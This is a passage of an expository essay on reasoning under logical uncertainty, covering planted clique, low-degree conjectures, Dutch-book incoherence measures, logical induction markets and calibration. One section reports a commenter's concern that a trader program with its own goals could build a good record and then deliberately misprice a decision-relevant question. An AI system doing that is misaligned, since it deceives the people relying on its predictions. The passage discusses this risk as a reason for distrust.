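The degree-2 beliefs about the three programs show what can happen when updating uses up the degree. Suppose each program is equally likely to print yes or no. After running program 1, the reasoner thinks that each of the other two has a 3/4 chance of differing from it. Programs 2 and 3 can differ from each other only if one of them matches program 1, and the chance of that is at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But before the run, the reasoner thought they had a 3/4 chance of differing. That chance is an average over program 1's two possible outputs,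 so it must be at least 3/4 after one of those outputs. No genuine distribution over programs 2 and 3 fits the updated beliefs for that output, because the chance would exceed the limit of 1/2.

Instead of conditioning, the reasoner can add the new fact to its list of constraints and compute a fresh degree-d pseudo-distribution. This preserves the degree and takes another n^O(d) steps, so it is tractable. But many pseudo-distributions usually fit the constraints, so the new probabilities depend on the rule the reasoner uses to choose among them, and they need not equal the old ones conditioned on the fact. Weaker consistency therefore makes a kind of updating tractable, but in general the reasoner has to give up Bayes' rule or lose some consistency each time it learns something.

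### The beliefs of a bounded Bayesian

The computer scientist Boaz Barak nevertheless thinks that sum-of-squares estimates are a promising model of what a Bayesian with limited time would believe. In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, he observes that most programs produce nothing useful if stopped early, but some give better answers the longer they run. Sum-of-squares is of the second kind, since raising the degree d of the pseudo-distribution takes more time and gives better estimates. Barak hopes that in some cases one such method is the best available, so that its intermediate state describes what every observer with similar computing power knows.

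Barak's main example is the planted clique problem. Someone flips a coin for each pair of points in a network of n points to decide whether to link them, then secretly chooses k points and links all of them to one another, which makes them a clique. The task is to judge from the finished network whether a particular point, such as point 17, is in the planted clique.

With a million points and a planted clique of 100, the network almost certainly determines the answer, because chance alone produces cliques of only a few dozen points. The answer is therefore a logical fact for anyone who has the network. But known fast methods fail when the clique is much smaller than the square root of the number of points, here 1,000. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) lists planted clique among the problems that researchers believe are hard in this way.

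A bounded observer might start with the prior probability k/n, or 0.01%, and then look at statistics that are easy to compute. A typical point has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500, and a clique member has about 50 more. (Barak gives the increase as k, but about half of those links would have been there anyway.) If point 17 has 501,000 links, that count is about 1.215 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, so the probability rises to about 0.0122%. If no link joins points 17 and 27, the observer should also be certain that they are not both in the clique.

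The same observer would form beliefs about a clique that doesn't exist. If someone lied and the network is purely random, the observer can't tell, and will still give point 17 some probability of belonging to the clique. Barak compares this to the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. Similarly, given a formula of "and", "or" and "not" that is nearly too constrained to satisfy, an observer may have opinions about the 17th variable in a satisfying list of values even if no such list exists.

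### Pseudo-calibration

Barak wants the estimates to be calibrated. In its basic form, this means that the average estimate must equal the average truth, averaged over hidden facts drawn from the prior and the data they generate. An observer who ignores the network and always answers k/n meets this condition, so Barak also asks that the estimates respect some efficient rules of inference, such as the sum-of-squares tests.

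Combining evidence from links, triangles and larger patterns by hand soon becomes complicated. According to Barak, earlier researchers managed it only for polynomials up to degree four. Barak and five colleagues instead used an approach called pseudo-calibration, which requires each estimate to be a low-degree polynomial in the links and calibration to hold even after multiplying by any low-degree function of the network.

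The condition determines the estimates. Let w be 1 if point 17 is in the clique and 0 otherwise, and let eⱼ be +1 if a link joins points 17 and j and −1 if none does. In networks with a planted clique, w × eⱼ averages about (k/n)², because eⱼ averages zero unless both points are in the clique. Pseudo-calibration requires the estimate of w, multiplied by eⱼ, to have the same average over purely random networks. In those networks the links are independent coin flips, so this average is just the coefficient of eⱼ in the estimate. The estimate for w therefore begins

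k/n + (k/n)² × (sum of eⱼ over all other points j) + …

With 501,000 links, the sum is about 2,000, and these terms come to 1.2 times k/n. Adding the terms for pairs of links at point 17 brings the factor to 1.215, the same as in the Bayesian calculation. The update from the number of links follows from the calibration condition, so nobody had to choose it separately.

The hard part is proving that every square still gets a non-negative estimate. Once this is proved, we know the sum-of-squares method at that degree can't rule out a clique of size k, even in a random network that has none.

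Barak connects this to how mathematicians think about primes. A bounded observer can work out that large primes are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 and other small numbers, and treat them as otherwise random, with the right density. In a simple case, the observer estimates that an odd number near 10^100 has a 1 in 115 chance of being prime. Barak believes a full theory of computational Bayesian probabilities has yet to be discovered and would go far beyond sums of squares.

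Pseudo-calibration still starts from a known way of generating problems at random, and averages over the problems it generates. We have one for planted cliques, but for open questions in arithmetic we would first have to find one, which is much the same problem as finding a good logical prior.

### Do these beliefs speak for every efficient reasoner?

Barak's hope that one method might represent all efficient observers has a precise relative. In a 2018 thesis, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that low-degree polynomials are as good as any efficient algorithm at detecting certain kinds of hidden structure. Let P be the distribution of networks with the structure and Q the distribution of purely random ones. The degree-D advantage is the largest value, over polynomials f of degree at most D, of

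(average of f under P − average of f under Q) / (standard deviation of f under Q)

If the advantage is small, no low-degree statistic separates the two kinds of network well. In the conjecture's polynomial-time form, if the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0, then no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the two apart after each link has been replaced by a coin flip with some fixed probability. The conjecture also requires that relabelling the points doesn't change P.

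The noise is included because of equations such as "an even number of programs 4, 9 and 20 print yes". Buhai and colleagues note that low-degree polynomials, even at degrees proportional to n, cannot distinguish random equations of this type from equations that have a solution, though Gaussian elimination can in polynomial time. Exact conditioning took little computation for these same theorems. Gaussian elimination fails if a small fraction of the equations are wrong, whereas low-degree polynomial methods tend to tolerate errors. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) explains that noise damps the high-degree information these polynomials miss and largely preserves the low-degree structure they measure.

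The conjecture is false. Buhai and colleagues first refuted a broader version, which matched degree D with a running time of about n^D. They hid an error-correcting code in a network so that the advantage was zero up to a degree close to n. If the noise is low enough, a test can detect the code in time n^O(log n), which is slower than polynomial but far faster than the broader version predicted.

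In July 2026, Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the polynomial-time version. Mao's construction gives each point a hidden position and computes every link from the positions of its two ends, using a randomly chosen rule. Any small set of links looks exactly like independent coin flips, but a fast test finds the pattern:

1. Choose a number of "anchor" points proportional to log n, and about √n other points.
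2. For each of the other points, record which anchors it links to, as a string of bits.
3. Extend each string with the products of its bits, taken several at a time.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended strings are linearly dependent modulo 2.

In a random network, the extended strings are almost certainly linearly independent. In a planted one, every bit is a low-degree polynomial in the point's hidden position, and every product of a few bits is a polynomial of somewhat higher but still low degree. The extended strings therefore fit into a space with fewer dimensions than there are strings, which makes them linearly dependent. Each string depends on relatively few links, so if the noise is low enough, it leaves enough strings unchanged that those strings are linearly dependent by themselves. The test takes about n² steps, which is proportional to the number of possible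 links.

In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) prove a positive result for strings of bits rather than networks. If all the positions in a string are interchangeable, and low-degree polynomials can't tell the strings from random ones, then no test can do so once noise is added, however long the test runs. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives a noisy problem that a polynomial-time algorithm solves although low-degree predictions suggest it is exponentially hard, but the points in that problem are not interchangeable.

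None of this makes planted clique easier. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) uses "low-degree conjecture" loosely for the belief that, for a certain class of problems, all polynomial-time algorithms fail when low-degree polynomials do. The counterexamples don't rule out every belief of this kind. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that efficient methods can still detect after noise, but how to do that naturally is an open problem. Excluding such structure would be a serious loss for a reasoner interested in mathematics. Arithmetic has a lot of it, and its theorems come without noise, so low-degree beliefs may leave out much of what an efficient reasoner could know.

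### Measuring incoherence instead

Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the usual standard of coherence but measure how far a reasoner falls short of it. They point out that rounding coherent probabilities to either ten decimal places or two can produce incoherent odds, and it would be strange to call the two equally irrational.

Their measure uses the Dutch book. A bookie announces a fair price for each of several quantities, and a gambler chooses how much to buy or sell at those prices. The bookie's rate of incoherence is the gain the gambler can guarantee, divided by a sum called the escrow, which reflects the size of the bets. Without this division, the gambler could double the measure by doubling every stake.

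Suppose exactly one of three statements is true, and the bookie prices a $1 bet on each at 50, 30 and 10 cents. The gambler buys all three for 90 cents and is sure to collect a dollar, for a profit of 10 cents. If the escrow is the total of the stakes, $3, the rate is 0.10/3, or about 3%.

For a mathematical constant, Seidenfeld and colleagues use the size of the stake as the escrow. The incoherence of a single price is then its distance from the true value. The sixth decimal digit of pi is 2, so someone who prices it at 4.5, the average of the ten possible digits, has an incoherence of 2.5. If a calculation leads them to lower the price to 2.1, their incoherence falls to 0.1. Under this measure, thinking and computing can make a person more rational by degrees, which answers part of Savage's challenge.

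Bayes' rule is still useful to an incoherent bookie. Suppose the bookie above has to price a bet on the third statement that is called off if the second is true. Applying Bayes' rule to the incoherent prices gives 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 17 cents. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that pricing the bet this way never increases the rate at which the gambler can guarantee the bookie a loss.

They also prove that incoherence can disappear with enough data. The reasoner starts with an incoherent prior that gives some weight to every possible value of an unknown number, then sees independent observations whose probabilities, given the number, are coherent and differ from one value to another. If it keeps applying Bayes' rule, its probabilities almost surely concentrate on the true value and its incoherence tends to zero. This gives a new way to learn about pi from random points in a circle. The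 statistician can know all along that the hit rate is 2/π, start with an incoherent, spread-out prior over its value, and no longer need a Stooge to hide what the number is.

This is a good account of estimating a constant by random sampling, but it leaves out much of how people learn mathematics. It needs observations with coherent, known probabilities, and most theorems are nothing like repeated random draws. When your friend points out that your formula for the cone also works for a flat ring, you have to decide how much this fact should change your confidence in the formula and in everything that depends on it. The theory does not supply the algorithm a reasoner needs to correct many other probabilities at once using known or suspected facts, even while those probabilities are incoherent.

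The reasoner also cannot use its own rate of incoherence as a guide, because measuring how far its price for a digit is from the true digit would require computing the digit. It could perhaps use higher-level Bayesian reasoning to decide what to compute next and how to revise its beliefs. But it would then need a prior about its own methods, and nobody has shown which priors would make this process converge.

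## Does logical induction replace Bayesian updating?

Demski's method achieves coherence in the limit, but this guarantees nothing about a reasoner's beliefs at any finite time. Requiring certainty about everything with a proof of at most n symbols doesn't help, because the reasoner's belief in a theorem is still unconstrained until n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, tried to constrain beliefs at finite times by testing them on whole sequences of sentences. Suppose a polynomial-time program can write down sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Writing down φₙ may be easy even when proving it is very hard. A reasoner that revises its probabilities in stages is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

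1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, the probability of φₙ at stage n converges as n grows.
3. If, for every n, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, their probabilities at stage n tend to add up to 1.

The third condition is the most important. If ψₙ and χₙ are both contradictions, then φₙ must be a theorem, and its probability at stage n has to approach 1, even if its proof is far too long to find by stage n. The conditions also apply to a sequence that repeats one sentence forever, so the probability of each sentence converges to a coherent limit.

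The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* modifies Demski's. At stage n it draws 2ⁿ random programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and reads the output as a list of sentences. It adds each list to the sentences already accepted unless the enlarged collection fails a consistency check. A collection fails if a proof of up to 2ⁿ symbols derives a contradiction from it, or if there is some sentence φ for which the algorithm could add neither φ nor not-φ. The second rule avoids a problem that later affected Appel's design. The reasoner recognises patterns after few stages, but the search is so large that a single stage may take exponential time or longer.

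The conditions are also too weak, because they don't constrain the probabilities of sentences like "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7", which belong to families where some members are true and others false, with no provable pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect inductively coherent beliefs to give such a sentence a probability of 10%. Another algorithm, designed to pass the Benford test, which requires such probabilities, could do so, but nobody knew how to combine it with inductive coherence.

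### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction*, which came out later the same year, replaced the list of conditions with a single one. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day n means a probability of 75% on that day. The set-up has three parts:

- The market is a program that sets a price for every sentence on every day.
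- The deductive process is a slow program that publishes theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy says how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on all the prices up to and including that day's.

We calculate a trader's net worth on day n by valuing its holdings in each plausible world. A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by day n. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and any sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

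A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

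This weakens the Dutch book argument much as Hacking wanted, with the plausible worlds playing the role of his personally possible ones. A bookie who happens to know a digit of pi can still win a bet against a logical inductor, but no efficient bookie can keep winning without limit while risking only a bounded amount.

### A price that lags behind a pattern

Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although PA has no general proof of this. Let sentence n be "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". Each sentence is a theorem, because running the program on input n proves it. Suppose also that the deductive process publishes sentence n on day n², and that on day n the market prices sentence n at 60 cents, however many earlier sentences have turned out true.

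A simple trader buys one share, waits for the proof, then buys the next:

| Day | What happens | Net worth in the worst plausible world |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Buys sentence 2 for $0.60 | −$0.60 |
| 4 | Proof of sentence 2 arrives; buys sentence 4 | −$0.20 |
| 16 | Proof of sentence 4 arrives; buys sentence 16 | $0.20 |
| 256 | Proof of sentence 16 arrives; buys sentence 256 | $0.60 |
| 65,536 | Proof of sentence 256 arrives; buys sentence 65,536 | $1.00 |

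The trader never risks more than 60 cents, and its worst-case value rises by 40 cents every round, so it exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion therefore can't keep the price at 60 cents. A price of 90 cents fails too, because the same trader would gain 10 cents a round. The price of sentence n on day n has to approach $1.

The trader can profit without analyzing the program or explaining why the pattern holds, but it does so very slowly. To gain $10 it needs 25 proofs, and the last arrives on a day whose number has about ten million digits. A trader that reinvests all its winnings needs only six proofs, but the sixth still arrives on day 2^64.

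### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List all polynomial-time traders. Nobody can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs each program with each possible time limit and ignores any output that comes late. Trader k may start trading on day k.
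2. For each trader, make copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
3. Combine all the copies into one big trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b).
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader's trades for day n gain at most $1/2ⁿ in any world at all.

The combined trader's total gain therefore always stays below $1. If some trader exploited the market, its losses would be bounded, so the copy with a large enough budget would make exactly the same trades and gain without limit. The combined trader holds a fixed fraction of that copy's trades, and all the other copies together can cost it at most $2, so it would also gain without limit. This contradicts the $1 limit.

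The fourth step works only because strategies have to depend continuously on prices. A trader can buy a full share below 85 cents, nothing above 90, and a steadily shrinking amount in between, but it can't jump from a full share to nothing at 90 cents. Suppose two copies are trading one sentence. The first has weight 1/4 and buys 0.9 − p shares at a price of p dollars. The second has weight 1/8 and buys 0.3 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.05 shares after weighting and the second sells 0.05, so the combined trader makes no trade.

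If the sentence turns out true, the first copy gains 1.5 cents at the second's expense. Copies that keep losing use up their budgets and stop affecting prices, which is reminiscent of how a Bayesian mixture shifts weight from bad hypotheses to good ones. With many sentences the balancing price is harder to find, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. (The combined trader may still buy at $1 or sell at $0, where it has nothing to gain.)

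Unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, a trader does not have to predict everything. If φ costs less than "not not φ", a trader can buy φ and sell "not not φ" without an opinion on whether φ is true. The commenter on Demski's post about filtered evidence had asked for incomplete hypotheses of this kind.

### What the criterion guarantees

The example of the lagging price generalizes. If a polynomial-time program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. The day-n prices of φ_{n²} and φ_{10n³ + 3} also tend to $1, because a polynomial-time program can list those theorems too. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

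The prices also come to satisfy relations between sentences that nobody can settle yet. In the example of the slow program, the prices on day n of "it prints 0 on input n", "it prints 1 on input n" and "it prints 2 on input n" tend to add up to $1. If exactly three of seven sentences are true each time, the seven prices tend to add up to $3. The same holds for any linear relation whose instances a polynomial-time program can list.

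Logical inductors also pass the test that inductively coherent beliefs might fail. Suppose PA settles every sentence in a sequence φ₁, φ₂, …, and the long-run fraction of truths is the same number p in every infinite subsequence a trader could pick out, even using the market's prices. Then the price of φₙ on day n tends to p. For example, if no trader can compute a useful prediction of very remote digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

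The guarantee about calibration is weaker than it may sound. Consider all the days on which φₙ has a price between a and b, assuming there are infinitely many. If the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to a value between a and b. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often, but may be far outside it in between. (The precise version counts sentences near the edges of the range fractionally, to keep everything continuous.)

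Garrabrant and colleagues use an example to show why one can't require a good reasoner to look well calibrated at all times. They arrange sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and assign each block its own remote digit of pi. All the sentences in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute those digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But each block contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so at the end of a block either at least 90% of them have been true or at most about 10% have. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time, although its probabilities are right.

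A stronger guarantee applies when a polynomial-time program can determine whether the earlier sentences in a subsequence are true before the market prices the next one. The average error on that subsequence then tends to zero. For example, this would apply to a sequence of digits if someone checked each digit before betting on the next.

The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If a price kept falling below 30 cents and rising above 70, the trader would make more than 40 cents on each swing. This argument holds whatever order the deductive process publishes theorems in, so prices converge even against Demski's troll, as long as a program could carry out the troll's plan. The theorem about trolls does not apply, because a logical inductor does not set its prices by conditioning a fixed prior. As with Eisenstat's prior, the beliefs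 may still swing widely before they settle.

The limiting prices are fully coherent with PA, and sentences that PA leaves open get limits strictly between $0 and $1. So the price of "every number passes this check" converges to $1 only if PA proves the sentence. If a program never halts but PA can't prove that, the price of "it halts" stays above some positive value forever. But the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" still tends to $0 for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

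Logical inductors also handle the self-referring programs that ruled out computable coherent priors. Let Dₙ print 1 if the price of "Dₙ prints 1" is below 50 cents on day n, and print 0 otherwise. If traders could jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous strategies, the price on day n tends to 50 cents as n grows, and it gets so close that no efficient trader can profit from knowing which side it will fall on. After day n, the output is a fact about a finished computation, and the price moves to $0 or $1.

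### What happens to conditioning

Garrabrant and colleagues still define conditional probabilities for a logical inductor, calculating them from each day's prices with the usual formula. They have to cap the result at 100%, because on a given day the price of "φ and ψ" may still be higher than the price of ψ, even though a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. If "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped probability of φ given ψ would be 1,200%.

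"Logical Induction" then proves that conditioning preserves the logical induction criterion. If we condition each day's prices from a logical inductor for PA on a sentence ψ, the resulting sequence is a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom. We can also condition on a growing list of sentences, adding one each day, if a polynomial-time program can produce the list. For example, we can start with a logical inductor for a theory with no arithmetic axioms and condition on PA's axioms one by one.

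This theorem is about whole sequences of prices and leaves single updates largely unconstrained. Suppose that on day 100 the price of the cone formula being right, given that it agrees with the ring, is 83 cents. On day 101 the deductive process publishes a proof that the formula does agree. The theorem doesn't require the new price to be 83 cents. It could differ because the traders have had another day to compute, and the process may have published other theorems too.

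A weaker link between today's and tomorrow's beliefs survives. Bayesians who update by conditioning can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. If they think that tomorrow's probability will be either 80% or 40%, with equal chances, today's must be 60%. Logical inductors obey the same rule in the limit. For a sentence φₙ from an efficiently listed sequence and a later day f(n),

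price of φₙ on day n ≈ the expected value, by day n's prices, of its price on day f(n)

and the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows. So the prices keep one of the main consequences of conditioning even though they don't move by conditioning.

The guarantee no longer holds if ψ turns out to be false. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a kind most experts thought did not exist. Once the theorem was proved, assuming it false led to a contradiction, from which anything follows. Before the proof appears, a logical inductor may well have reasonable prices conditional on the theorem being false, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved that it does. A reasoner who does not yet know a program's output and wants to plan for each possibility has to condition on several outputs, only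 one of which is consistent with PA.

### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. They give no formula for the running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. To enforce the traders' budgets, the algorithm must find the worst case among all plausible worlds, which again involves the satisfiability problem. It then finds prices by trying one list of fractions after another.

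The market is therefore ahead of the deductive process only when we count in days, because computing the prices for day n may take much longer than running the program whose output they concern. The guarantee still has some value because it covers theorems of any difficulty. Computing day n's prices takes a fixed, though enormous, amount of time, and for programs that run even longer, a logical inductor can learn the pattern before anyone could finish running them.

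For any logical inductor, there is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin ε, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin ε and a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is below 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can compute such days.

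The criterion even permits nonsensical prices on any particular day. One can set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on each of the first trillion days, and it will still be a logical inductor. Traders exploit a market only by gaining without limit, and a finite number of bad days offers only finite gains. The complaint that led to inductive coherence therefore still applies in a milder form. Sentences in an efficiently listed family no longer have to wait for their own proofs, but nobody can say which of them will have sensible prices.

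### Updating behind the scenes

In the original proposal, a reasoner runs a computation, states the result, and conditions on it. A logical inductor gets results in two ways. First, the deductive process publishes theorems, which rule out worlds and so change the value of the traders' holdings. Second, the traders run computations themselves. Each trader has more time to compute every day, and one may use it to finish running a program and then buy shares in the answer. The price then moves towards the truth, even though the deductive process has not published the answer as a theorem and the inductor has not conditioned on it.

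In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with a variant called a universal Garrabrant inductor, which makes no explicit reference to logic. To get a probability for the 10^100th binary digit of pi, we first condition the inductor on enough of PA's axioms to define pi and the digit's position. On day 10, the probability that the digit is 0 is about 50%, since the inductor has had no time to compute it. On day 10^100, the probability is close to 0 or 1. We condition on the same axioms both times, so the change must come from the traders.

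This leaves no way to work out what a logical inductor would have believed if a computation that returned 0 had returned 1 instead. A Bayesian with a fixed prior that allows both answers can condition on the 1. Benson-Tilsen points out that a logical inductor's current prices already reflect the 0, and that there is no stated fact to remove. Going back to an old set of prices would remove that result, but also everything else the traders have worked out since. This matters most to an agent that chooses its policies from a fixed prior, because it could not do so with beliefs that absorb results in this way.

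A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post sees a problem with hidden updating even for plain prediction, and finds it more interesting than the application to decisions. The traders are arbitrary programs, and some may pursue goals of their own. Such a trader could make money with good predictions for a long time, then deliberately misprice a question whose answer affects what the market's users do. Apart from this risk, hidden updating may seem harmless or even desirable for prediction, since people also change their minds after thinking without being able to list every step.

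The trader would lose money on the bad prediction, and its budget limits how many it can make. But the criterion only rules out unlimited exploitation, so it permits a finite number of bad predictions, which could be on the questions that matter most. The commenter concludes that we shouldn't trust a logical inductor's judgments at finite times, even after it has run for more than long enough to learn every logical fact we know. The commenter says the same worry applies to Solomonoff's universal prior, whose hypotheses are also arbitrary programs.

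With explicit conditioning, one could at least list the facts that went into a belief. In logical induction, a belief is a market price that balances the demands of every trader in the mixture, so it doesn't come with such a list.

### Cheaper and more general versions

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to allow fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the construction would work equally well with traders limited to linear time instead of polynomial time, though the resulting inductor would miss any pattern its traders were too slow to find. They also suggest choosing a narrow subject, using a modest collection of fast traders, and finding approximately stable prices by gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether this approach would learn logical patterns well in practice.

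The framework can also be applied to any statements that can be true or false, given a process that reveals facts about them. Some statements could be about the pixels of a webcam image and others about arithmetic, so that one market learned from both observation and proof. In the limit, the prices also predict sequences of bits at least as well as Solomonoff's universal prior, up to a constant factor, and on some sequences they do better by more than any constant factor. One reason is that they give positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of PA, whereas the universal prior gives this set zero probability. This confirms Garrabrant's earlier explanation of why conditioning the universal prior on numbered sentences can go wrong.

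*Math for AI Safety*, a recent survey (Levine, 2026), still presents the 2016 criterion as an answer to logical uncertainty. It discusses programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot either finds the proof or doesn't, but Levine suggests that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need graded confidence, which it could get from the price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues. With the 2016 algorithm, however, computing that price would take far longer than most opponents would wait.

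Such a program would also need to reason about its opponent in particular, but a logical inductor cannot direct its computation toward a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture. The algorithm cannot concentrate on sentences relevant to the conjecture, or stop once the answer is good enough for the decision at hand. Savage's question about the effort of thinking therefore remains open.

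Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer moved the focus from beliefs to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. The theory requires that the agent's own estimates not be too high on average in the long run. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects. The agent may reject such a hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its predictions.

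Suppose that one of the options each day is a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of pi is a 7. If no hypothesis in the collection can predict the digits, the agent learns to value such tickets at 10 cents. This is the bet that Savage worried about, and the agent can handle it without computing the digit. As the number of decisions grows, the agent can need only slightly more computing time per decision than the hypotheses it tests. But it learns only about the choices it faces and has no probabilities for sentences in general, so it has no distribution to condition on a newly computed fact. Such a fact affects its choices only if some hypothesis uses it.

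## How much computation does calibration cost?

A logical inductor becomes calibrated only after more computation than anyone could carry out, but calibration alone can require almost none. About one in 230 numbers near 10^100 is prime. Someone who assigns every number of that size a 0.43% probability of being prime, without testing any of them, will be well calibrated on numbers picked at random.

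This forecaster lacks resolution, which is how far its probabilities separate true statements from false ones. A better forecaster could divide each number by the 25 primes below 100. If one of them divides it exactly, the number is composite and the forecaster assigns a probability of 0. About 12% of numbers have no such divisor, and all the primes are among them, so about 3.6% of that group are prime. Forecasting 3.6% for these numbers and 0 for the rest is as well calibrated as forecasting 0.43% for every number, and much more useful.

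Log loss measures the difference. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer, so a forecaster who was certain and right has a log loss of zero.

| Method | Forecast that the number is prime | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every number | 0.43% | 0.028 |
| Division by the primes below 100 | 0 or 3.6% | 0.019 |
| Full primality test | 0 or 100% | 0 |

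Even the full primality test runs in polynomial time, using a method that Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found in 2002. For many other questions, such as the values of very distant digits of pi, nobody knows a fast method, so a reasoner has to settle for the resolution it can reach with the computation available.

Resolution can decide whether to take a bet. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a friend who sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers you 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You should accept if the chance that it is prime is above 1 in 11, or 9%. The prime number theorem alone gives 6.3%, so you would decline. But the number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 and brings it to about 24%, so you should accept. (You would lose, since the number is 271 × 28,099.)

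### Calibration against a test class

A forecaster that gives every number near 10^100 a 0.43% chance of being prime fails a check that takes very little computation, because no multiple of 3 in that range is prime. We can make calibration more demanding by listing the checks a forecaster has to pass.

Let x be a question drawn at random from some distribution. Let g(x) be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let h(x) be the forecast. A test f gives each question a weight between 0 and 1, and the forecaster passes if

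|average of f(x) × (g(x) − h(x))| ≤ ε

where ε is the error we are willing to tolerate. For example, a test that gives weight 1 to multiples of 3 and 0 to everything else checks whether the forecasts for multiples of 3 are right on average. A test class F is a set of such tests, usually all those that some limited amount of computation can carry out. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, use the standard name "multiaccurate" for a forecaster that passes every test in F.

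The tolerance ε has to suit the question. The flat forecast's error on the test for multiples of 3 is only 0.43%/3, or about 0.0014, so it passes if ε is 0.01. Even a forecast of 0 for every number passes every possible test at that tolerance, because fewer than 1% of the numbers are prime. To learn anything about primes of this size, we would need an ε of about 0.0001.

### The regularity lemma

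The main positive result is the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, which *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proves for any finite set of questions. There is a predictor h that passes every test in F and is little more complex than the tests, no matter how hard the true answers are to compute. This holds even if the questions are whether programs halt, which no algorithm can decide in general.

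The proof builds h by repeated correction:

1. Start by forecasting 1/2 for every question.
2. If h passes every test in F, stop.
3. Otherwise some test f fails. If the average of f × (g − h) is above ε, add εf(x) to the forecast for every x. If it is below −ε, subtract εf(x) instead.
4. Replace any forecast above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0, then go back to step 2.

To see that this stops, consider the average of (g − h)², the squared error. It starts at 1/4, because every forecast is 1/2 away from the truth. When we add εf, the squared error changes by

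−2ε × (average of f × (g − h)) + ε² × (average of f²)

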